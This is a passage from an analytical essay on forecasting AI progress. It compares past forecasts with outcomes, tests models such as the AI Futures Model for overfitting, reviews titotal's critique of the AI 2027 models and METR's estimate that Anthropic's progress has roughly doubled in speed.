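| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's new task suite showed a steeper trend, and newly tested models stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so about a third of his revision came from a new opinion about the milestone rather than a faster trend.

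In August the group ran the model with the time-horizon trend and with each of its two alternatives. All three versions gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

Less than three months later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues used that estimate to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4%. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier.

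A rough calculation shows why the model's probability for this was so low. Even with a labor exponent of 0.35, the top of the range in Kwa's simpler model, AI would have to multiply research labor about 4.5-fold to speed up progress 1.7-fold. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled coding speed. An April survey of Anthropic's staff had produced an average estimate of fourfold, but he discounted it, partly because a METR study had measured gains of 4% to 20%. If the staff's estimate was closer to the truth, the error was in one of the model's inputs rather than its structure.

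Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about the cause. The December revision had lowered the model's estimate of how much AI would help before full automation, and the November surprise concerned that same quantity. The revision may have been an improvement, since the older model left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Correcting one error can make a forecast less accurate if that error had been offsetting another.

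The outcome is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range for the total acceleration, AI's share would be only about 1.2-fold. In February the group graded AI's help with research as behind *AI 2027*, but the November estimate put it five months ahead. Much of that change comes from new evidence about a quantity everyone had previously estimated by judgment.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Kind | Date made | Outcome | Direction of error |
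|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-hour horizon in November 2026 (7-month doubling) | Single-driver | March 2025 | 27 hours, newer tasks | Too low |
| 32-hour horizon in November 2026 (4-month doubling) | Single-driver | March 2025 | 27 hours, newer tasks | Slightly too high |
| AI Digest: FrontierMath 40% at end of 2025 | Judgment | About January 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest: OSWorld 60% | Judgment | About January 2025 | 72.6% | Too low |
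| AI Digest: Cybench 62% | Judgment | About January 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified 88% | Judgment | About January 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest: revenue of $16 billion | Judgment | About January 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro 14% in 2026 | Judgment | 2025 | 33% soon after the survey | Too low |
| Todd: FrontierMath 32% at end of 2026 | Judgment | August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
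| AI researchers: famous math problem solved about 2054 | Judgment | December 2024 | September 2026 | Too late |
| Company leaders: events within six months | Judgment | 2025 to 2026 | Six to 18 months | Slightly too early |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon at end of 2026 | Judgment, based on a trend | January 2026 | 27 hours in November, newer tasks | Small; she called it too low in March |
| Cotra: over 100 hours at end of 2026 | Judgment | March 2026 | 27 hours in November, newer tasks | Probably too high |
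| *AI 2027* scenario | Multi-input models and judgment | April 2025 | 65% of forecast pace, later 75%, then 70–90% | Too fast overall, too slow on revenue |
| AI Futures Model: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | Feedback model | August 2026 | About 1.7-fold, by inference | Too slow |

Extrapolating the recent trend gave the best forecasts of time horizons, and people gave the best forecasts of benchmarks one year ahead. The multi-input forecasts were too fast in April 2025 and too slow in August 2026.

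### Why these scores are weak evidence

Only one group has endorsed dated, near-term forecasts from a feedback model. The compute-slowdown model by Whitfill and colleagues departs from the plain trend only around 2028, and GATE's most striking forecast is for economic growth in 2027. With parameters near the middle of their ranges, Kwa's model has algorithmic progress slowing slightly during 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic contradicts this, but the comparison covers only one company and one setting of the model's parameters. If the AI Futures Model was wrong, the chosen parameters could be the cause, and another group might have done better with the same equations.

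Most of these forecasts also rely on the same few measurements. Cotra, the LEAP panel's horizon question and the AI Futures Model all depended on METR's time horizons, so all three forecasts were affected when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and the measured trend steepened. The AI Futures Model's three methods agreed in August, but this was not independent confirmation, because they shared the same equations and the same people's estimates. The people involved overlap as well. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, now works at METR, and Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own forecasts.

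Most of the errors are in the same direction, so they should count for less than their number suggests. AI progress sped up after 2024, and nearly everyone who expected the older rate to return underestimated progress on every question. Because they share a cause, ten such misses are closer to one mistake than to ten separate ones. Anyone who always guessed "faster" would have scored well over these months without understanding why progress sped up. The results also depend on the date of scoring. In August 2025, Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster, and at that point the forecasters who had expected a leap looked wrong.

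*AI 2027* is also hard to score because it was never a median forecast. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events it describes, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that others on the team expected the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. If that reading is right, well-calibrated forecasters should expect reality to be slower four times out of five, and progress at 65% or 80% of the scenario's pace is no evidence that the team misjudged AI. Progress could be slower than the scenario and still faster than their medians implied.

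Full probability distributions avoid this problem, and the group published some in August 2026. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The two forecasts differ enough that events in the next few years could favor one of them. Both assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown, such as a government-ordered pause, would make them impossible to score.

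## Testing a model for overfitting

Forecasts can be scored only after the dates they cover, as with those for 2025 and 2026, so a forecaster also needs ways to check a model before relying on it. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past record, including its noise, so that fit is not evidence that the model will predict the future well.

AI forecasting is prone to overfitting because the record is so short. Kwa and colleagues fitted METR's time-horizon trend to 12 frontier models from six years. A two-parameter exponential gave an R² of at least 0.96, and they thought curves with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. Forecasting models that build on the same record can have dozens of parameters. Their inputs, such as compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency, also grew together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed.

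A close fit is easy to get. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a 1983 experiment in which Peach and Webb built 50 economic models from variables chosen at random from a large data bank. These models fitted about as well as established, published economic models.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up to show the problem in its purest form. Suppose that compute has grown 4-fold a year, the number of researchers 2-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. A forecaster believes that compute and researchers together produce the gains in efficiency, with a weight (an exponent) on each:

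growth in efficiency = 4^a × 2^b = 3

There is one equation and two unknowns, so many pairs of weights satisfy it. The table shows three of them.

| Weight on compute (a) | Weight on researchers (b) | Past growth in efficiency | Growth if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0 | 3-fold a year | None |
| 0.40 | 0.79 | 3-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
| 0 | 1.58 | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

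All three fit the past perfectly. Five years after compute stops growing, they put efficiency at 1, 16 and 243 times its starting level.

More years of the same steady growth wouldn't show which pair of weights is right. A year in which compute grew 5-fold could, because efficiency would then grow 3.6-fold under the first pair and 3-fold under the last. But estimates of algorithmic progress are far too rough to detect that difference, since Epoch AI's range is twofold to fiftyfold a year. Statisticians call this an identification problem because, under steady growth, the weights would remain unknown even if the data had no noise. Overfitting occurs when a computer picks one pair anyway because it happens to match small fluctuations in the record.

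Assumptions can hide the problem. Economists often require the weights to add up to 1, which leaves a single solution here, with growth of 1.3-fold a year after compute stops increasing. The forecast looks precise only because of that assumption.

Something similar happens with real technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law makes it fall with cumulative production. If cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −m/g, so both laws fit equally well. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found this pattern in data on 62 technologies, where production had nearly always grown roughly exponentially. The laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of production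 changes. If solar panel production sped up, for example, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, but Moore's law would not. The database had too few such cases to show which law predicts better.

One solution is to find data in which the inputs did not move together, as Whitfill and colleagues did with the Llama and Qwen models. Their test isolates the effect of compute on ability, but it can't separate researchers from experiments as sources of better algorithms, which is the question in the invented example. Whitfill and Wu studied that question with data on four companies, and the two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers.

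Another way to test for overfitting is to take the weights from a different data source. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) does this with a Cobb–Douglas formula that combines labor and compute, using an exponent of 0.2. With nothing left to adjust, the formula fits five decades of AI progress reasonably well. That is better evidence than a fit with free weights, but the share of the world's computing that went to AI research is uncertain, and the fit doesn't test what happens after compute stops growing.

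### Count the parameters against the data

The quickest test is to compare the number of fitted parameters with the number of data points. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten data points per parameter. METR's original trend had six per parameter, and its data points aren't fully independent, since a few companies built most of the models.

Even one or two extra parameters can change a forecast a lot. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of the results on METR's January suite, fitted four types of growth curve to the models' abilities. The table gives the mean dates at which each curve reaches two time horizons at 50% success.

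| Shape | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The four curves fit about equally well. The reanalysis compared them using a score that estimates how well a curve predicts each observation when that observation is left out of the fit. This guards against some overfitting, but it mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps within the record, and a forecast has to extend beyond the record. A METR researcher objected that the faster-growing curves might fit poorly if the data went back to 2019. The reanalysis added the older AI models, and the fits stayed close, though no single smooth curve fit the kink around 2024 well.

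A parameter count is harder to interpret when a forecaster guesses parameters instead of fitting them, as with many of the 33 in the AI Futures Model. A guess can't overfit data that the forecaster didn't use to set it. But the forecaster can still adjust guesses until the predicted date looks right, and the parameter count roughly indicates how much room there is to do that.

A forecaster can check whether the data changed their estimate of each parameter. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, starting from a range of plausible dates. Fitting hardly changed that range, so any date that such a model produces is essentially the forecaster's own guess.

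Forecasters with many short records can use fewer parameters by pooling the records. Nagy and colleagues wanted each of their 62 technologies to have its own starting error and rate of error growth, which would have taken 124 parameters. They instead treated these values as draws from one shared distribution, described by three parameters. AI has only one main record, but a forecaster can use the records of other technologies, as in the error bands based on Farmer and Lafond's work.

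### Backtest it

A forecaster who repeats a backtest from many past dates can see how quickly the errors grow.

Nagy and colleagues did this for six proposed laws of technological progress.

- Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.
- Nordhaus's law, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but made large, erratic errors on later ones. Nagy and colleagues called this a signature of overfitting and dropped it from the comparison.
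- A law that uses both annual and cumulative production did worse than Wright's law at long range. They blamed its extra parameter.

These are the closest historical parallels to adding a second driver to a forecast, and in both the second driver made long-range forecasts worse. The laws' weights had to be estimated from 10 to 39 years of data in which the drivers rose together, as in the invented example. A forecaster who knew the weights from another source might have done better.

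A backtest loses its value if the forecaster keeps adjusting the model until it passes. The M5 competition, a 2020 contest to forecast Walmart's sales, guarded against this well. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that teams received 1,913 days of data and could check their forecasts for the next 28 days on a public leaderboard, up to five times a day. The organizers then released those 28 days of data and scored the final forecasts on a further 28 days, for which teams had received no feedback. AI forecasters can do something similar by setting aside the latest year of data and testing their model on it only once.

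With so few frontier models, some researchers skip this step. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons using the whole dataset, because it's so small. Its stated aim is to find the point where growth starts to slow, which data from the early part of an S-curve can't pin down. The method also minimizes squared errors in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm, so a few recent models with horizons of hours count for far more than older ones with horizons of minutes. The fit therefore effectively depends on even fewer data points than the dataset contains.

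Feedback models are harder to test. In the METR note that introduced his eight-parameter model, Kwa wrote that a backtest is probably not feasible, because AI did little AI research before 2025 and the model is meant to forecast what happens when AI does more. Backtesting the research equation on older data is possible, but it would leave out the feedback loop. The remaining option is to fix the parameters in advance and score the model as new data arrive. Kwa's model has been tested this way for less than a year.

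### Vary one parameter at a time

In a sensitivity test, the forecaster varies one parameter across its plausible range, holds the others fixed, and records how much the forecast date changes. If the date depends heavily on a parameter that nobody can measure, the forecast is little better than a guess about that parameter.

Of the AI Futures Model's parameters, the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, fails this test most clearly. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. At d = 1, the horizon grows exponentially. When d is below 1, the doublings get easier, and the horizon reaches infinity after a finite amount of effective compute.

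While effective compute grows steadily, this amounts to a rule about time. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Suppose models have a five-hour horizon in November 2025, the first doubling takes four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 125 working years. Reaching that horizon would take 15.6 doublings.

| d | Each doubling, compared with the last | Date reached |
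|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Takes 5% longer | Mid-2033 |
| 1.00 | Takes the same time | Early 2031 |
| 0.92 | Takes 8% less time | Late 2028 |
| 0.90 | Takes 10% less time | Mid-2028 |
| 0.85 | Takes 15% less time | End of 2027 |

Kwa found that in the full AI Futures Model, this one parameter can move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. The range is wider there partly because compute growth slows in later years, which pushes late dates even later.

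There is a reasonable argument that d must eventually fall below 1. An AI that can do everything human experts can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must get easier at some point. In a note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate.

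Past data don't help much in choosing between curves with and without a bend, because both fit about equally well, and an apparent bend could be a measurement error. Most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so if the estimates are systematically off, the acceleration measured in 2025 is off too.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project tried to estimate d from his own experience with coding projects. He judged how hard it is to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years, before working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He says this isn't strong evidence. He kept a single median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fit the past poorly. The two values imply very different dates, so d is probably not a constant.

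Kwa responded by replacing the time horizon in his model with the share of research that AI has already automated, which he put at 25% to 50% in January 2026. He still needs a parameter for how fast that share rises. In his ranges, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. This parameter is also a guess, but repeated studies of how much AI speeds up researchers could narrow its range, and there is no comparable way to measure d until AI systems do much longer tasks.

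When Kwa varied his eight parameters, the speed of automation and the rate at which new ideas get harder to find mattered most. The division of weight between labor and compute had only a modest effect, which he attributes to both inputs growing quickly in the model. As in the invented example, the weights make almost no difference while both inputs grow, but they determine the forecast once compute stops growing. A sensitivity test therefore has to include the conditions the forecaster is worried about.

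Changing one parameter at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. In Kwa's model, slowing automation delays the 99% mark beyond 2036 only near the end of that parameter's range, and making ideas much harder to find delays it to 2034. Getting well past 2036 would take high values of both. Once the single-parameter test has found the two or three parameters that matter, the forecaster should vary them together.

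### Compare it with a simpler rival

The last test is to build the simplest model that could answer the same question and compare its forecast with the larger model's. If the forecasts agree, the extra parts aren't affecting the answer. If they disagree, the forecaster should be able to identify which part causes the difference and justify it.

Kwa's eight-parameter model did this for the AI Futures Model. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research, 2032, is close to the date Lifland gave for the Automated Coder at the start of 2026 and later than Kokotajlo's. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. The comparison is loose because the milestones differ, and the two models aren't independent because Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timelines models. The agreement is good evidence that most of the 25 extra parameters have little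 effect on when AI automates research, but it isn't evidence that the date is right. Some of those parameters exist mainly to forecast what happens after that point.

The natural baseline for a forecast of time horizons is a straight line fitted to their logarithms over time. In backtests by Nagy and colleagues, Moore's law, which uses only the date, was nearly as accurate as the best alternative. Accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecaster may therefore gain more from a realistic error band than from a better formula.

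### Titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models

Critics have rarely applied such tests to the large feedback models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the output of Davidson's model depends mostly on uncertain parameters, especially those for how fast and how far AI can automate research. It also says that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. Crox's rerun is a partial exception because he changed the inputs but kept the structure.

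*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal, is a hostile examination of the models behind *AI 2027*, the predecessors of the AI Futures Model. Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

titotal's most damaging finding came from running one of the models backward. Its multiplier for how much AI speeds up research was set at about 1.1 for early 2025 but came out at about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Lifland confirmed that this was a bug. The code was meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, but it interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, it gave 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. Fixing this alone delayed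 the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. A simple check against the past would have caught the error before publication.

Lifland and his colleagues then fixed everything that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few problems they found themselves. The median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They called changes of this size normal in a young field, which may be true. The shift also means that the published error came from the model's code and structure as well as from uncertain inputs, but their stated ranges covered only the inputs.

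Another objection concerned the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The reply is that lowering the starting horizon should also mean lengthening the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answer is coherent, but it means that the code treated the starting horizon and the first doubling time as separate parameters when they were not.

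The original version gave no error range for the 10%, and titotal thought the arguments for it were weak. Lifland conceded that the reasoning had been underdeveloped and later gave the parameter a range. He didn't concede the main point, and he now thinks the original 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth was too low because of the argument from infinite horizons. The case for an eventual bend is fairly strong, and METR's researchers made it too. But it doesn't establish that the bend starts within the next few years or that 10% is the right size, so titotal's criticism of the choice of this particular curve still stands.

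Titotal also fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data. They were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible reason for which data to ignore, gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never. Lifland and his colleagues agreed with all of this and said it would have suited their own blog.

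A year of new data has narrowed down the six curves, which more curve-fitting could not have done. The two fastest would have AI models handling tasks of about 250 hours at 80% reliability by mid-2026, but in April 2026 models had passed only three hours. METR's seven-month doubling time, starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, gives about one hour for April 2026, which is too low. The task suite has changed, which complicates the comparison, but the change can't account for how far off the two fastest curves are.

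titotal counted at least six parameters in one version of the model and 14 or more in another, against 11 data points. Lifland and his colleagues replied that simpler is better, all else equal, but that with a simpler model they would adjust for the missing factors by intuition, and writing the adjustments down is more transparent. That is a reasonable defense, since most of the parameters were judgments that anyone could inspect and change. But writing a factor down doesn't make it accurate, and each one needs a reason to be included.

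The larger model appeared to begin by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and predicting when AI would reach a score of 1.5. But the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead of the fitted date, and the two were quite different. According to the write-up, changing the curve's assumed ceiling made little difference, but the ceilings tested ran from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target. A curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5. Lifland and his colleagues clarified the text and left RE-Bench out of the next model, which amounts to accepting the criticism.

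### Simple and complex methods in other fields

Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods. The simple method was at least as accurate in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. That average weights each type of method by its total number of papers, including those without numbers, but counting only the 25 papers also gives 27%.

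Green and Armstrong define a simple method as one that its users can understand, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition, so their findings don't necessarily count against multi-input models. Breaking a problem into parts and forecasting each separately can count as simple, so a product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would probably qualify, although they warn that errors can multiply when the parts are multiplied. The AI Futures Model would be less likely to qualify. Green and Armstrong also call their assessments crude, and their reading of one paper's results was disputed by its authors.

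In one of their examples, a model that forecast television audiences for sporting events from one explanatory variable, fitted to 34 observations, had errors 37% smaller than models that used two or three. In another, a model that forecast US presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables beat the typical published model by 48%. More inputs can help when the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each one's weight from a short record.

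The best-known evidence on the subject comes from the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests that began more than 45 years ago. Green and Armstrong calculate that the simplest methods had errors 34% smaller than those of the complex methods in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second and only about 1% smaller in the third. They suggest that by then the contestants had learned to use simple methods and entered fewer bad complex ones.

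Some sophisticated methods did well in the fourth competition, which used 100,000 series, but others did poorly. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the winner, which mixed statistical and machine-learning techniques, was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark, a combination of simple methods. Twelve of the 17 best entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. All six pure machine-learning entries lost to the benchmark, and only one beat a basic no-change forecast. INSEAD Knowledge's summary, that sophisticated methods gained a significant edge, is more one-sided than these results.

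Complex methods won when they could learn from tens of thousands of series. An AI forecaster has one main series of a few dozen models. That is closer to the conditions in Green and Armstrong's review, where simple methods usually did as well or better.

### What a simple model leaves out

A simple model can leave out a factor that hasn't changed yet, which causes a systematic error that no backtest reveals. In the invented example, a trend line through past efficiency has only one growth rate, so it can't overfit much. But it forecasts 3-fold growth, the most optimistic of the three answers, whether or not compute stops growing.

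The expected squared error of a forecast is the square of its bias, plus its variance (how much the forecast would change if the data had been slightly different), plus unpredictable noise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simple model's forecasts are 12 months late on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, while a complex model's are right on average, with a standard deviation of 18 months. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is 12² + 6² = 180 for the simple model and 18² = 324 for the complex one, so the simple model is better. If the omitted factor made the simple model 24 months late on average, its expected squared error would be 24² + 6² = 612, and the complex model would be better.

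A forecaster can easily estimate a model's variance by refitting it to slightly different data, but bias is usually harder to estimate because it depends on what the forecaster has left out. A model can also include a factor and still be wrong, as Cotra's was because its value for algorithmic progress was too low. Complex models leave things out too. One person who works on AI safety and read the reply to titotal thought it more likely than not that superhuman AI requires another technical breakthrough. Nobody knows how long that would take, and a model without such a step is too confident about early dates.

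Fixing a model's parameters lowers the parameter count, but the true values remain uncertain and the forecast no longer reflects that uncertainty. Hobbhahn made this objection to Cotra's single values. In the time-horizon table, fixing d at 0.92 gives a date of late 2028, while letting d run from 0.85 to 1 gives dates from the end of 2027 to early 2031. Kwa kept his model small and still drew all eight parameters from ranges, so a modeler can use few parameters without treating any of them as known.

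## What happens to each kind of model when a trend breaks

Leaving a factor out of a model does little harm until that factor changes and causes a structural break. AI forecasters have faced three such breaks since 2010, and each made existing forecasts too slow. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, capability scores began rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic's models began improving faster after October 2025. Several forecasters expect a slowdown next, but none has happened yet.

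### Training compute around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2010 would have expected compute to grow eightfold in five years, but at the new rate it grew about a thousandfold.

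The old rate was close to Moore's law, so a steady research budget could keep up with it as chips got cheaper. The trend changed after 2010 because researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips and companies spent far more on single runs once those networks started winning contests, rather than because chips suddenly improved. A forecast of FLOP per dollar alone would have stayed roughly on track, as Moravec's did, but it would have missed the growth in training budgets.

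A forecaster who projected spending and chip prices separately would also have missed the break, because nothing in the earlier spending record suggested it was coming. Afterward, that forecaster could have seen that the spending trend had changed and the price trend hadn't. Knowing this helps in judging how long the new rate can last, since spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

No one documented the break for years. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and OpenAI added the slower earlier record only in 2019. The delay came mostly from a lack of data, because a thousandfold difference is easy to see once someone has collected the numbers. The first estimate of the new rate was also too high. Doubling every 3.4 months is almost twelvefold growth a year, while the six-month doubling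 time that Sevilla and colleagues found is fourfold growth.

### Capability growth in 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

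The date of the break is uncertain. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch AI's index. The dates may differ because scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, and a jump pushes the break earlier if the method fits two lines that have to meet. A contributor to the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* refitted the break in METR's data many times, leaving out some points each time. The median date was April 2024, and the middle half of the dates ran from February to May 2024, but one in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023.

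Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests another description of the same change. It fits several curves to four measures of ability and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, it finds strong evidence of faster progress than a single line from 2023 would give. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates rises 14 points a year, and one for other models, which rises 6. On this account, a new kind of model started on a steeper line and took the lead, without any existing trend bending.

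A forecaster could have seen clear evidence of a jump within three months of the first reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the index in June 2024. At 8 points a year, the best model should have reached about 134 by December, but o1 scored 142, with an interval of 140 to 144.

Showing that the slope had changed took much longer. If o1 had been a one-off jump and the old rate had then resumed, the best score in November 2025 would have been about 150, or 151 starting from the top of o1's interval. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, and the bottom of its interval was 151.5. The one-off explanation therefore did not become hard to defend until 14 months after the first reasoning model, and the margin was narrow. These are Epoch AI's later estimates, so forecasters at the time had less evidence.

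A model based on training compute would have missed this break too. Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning and part from compute used at run time, but the product formula counts only training compute. A forecaster with perfect projections of its inputs would still have underestimated the best models of 2025, and the missing progress would have shown up later as an unexplained rise in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's model allowed extra run-time compute to make up for less training, but a forecaster using it would still have had to guess how much run-time compute companies would use.

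If critics are right that training compute grew little between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have expected a slowdown just as progress sped up.

### How long a break takes to show

Suppose the time horizon is five hours when its doubling time drops from seven months to 3.6 months, the figure Kinniment and colleagues found. The table compares the two paths.

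| Months after the break | Horizon at the old rate | Horizon at the new rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 hours | 16 hours | 1.75 |
| 12 | 16 hours | 50 hours | 3.1 |
| 18 | 30 hours | 160 hours | 5.4 |
| 24 | 54 hours | 508 hours | 9.4 |

The measurement error for one model can be as large as these differences. The 95% interval that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, so measuring a single model can't distinguish the two paths until they differ by a factor of about 3.5. That takes more than 13 months, or about 19 months if the starting point is equally uncertain.

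Results from several models give stronger evidence of a break than a result from one. Suppose METR tests one leading model every two months, each with an interval as wide as that of Opus 4.6, and the errors are independent. Suppose the forecaster also knows exactly where the old trend stood and when the break began. After five models, or ten months, the forecaster has slightly better than an even chance of rejecting the old rate at the 95% confidence level.

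In practice the forecaster also has to find the date of the break. The search tends to pick a date where noise looks like a break, so it requires stronger evidence. The econometrician Donald Andrews showed in 1993 that the change in slope has to be about three standard errors instead of two. In the same example, that takes about 14 months. The wait is longer still because the errors aren't independent. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if the longest ones are easier than METR estimated, all the recent models will look too good.

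METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, up from five hours a year earlier. On a log scale, 27 hours is almost exactly halfway between the table's two 12-month values, so these two measurements alone can't show which rate is right. The 3.6-month estimate comes from a trend across models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually have only public scores, but in 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building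 AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic builds AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. The change in speed comes from a two-part line fitted to the AECI scores.

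| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times its earlier speed, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

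METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed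 their work. METR added that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

#### A jump, a steeper slope or a late arrival

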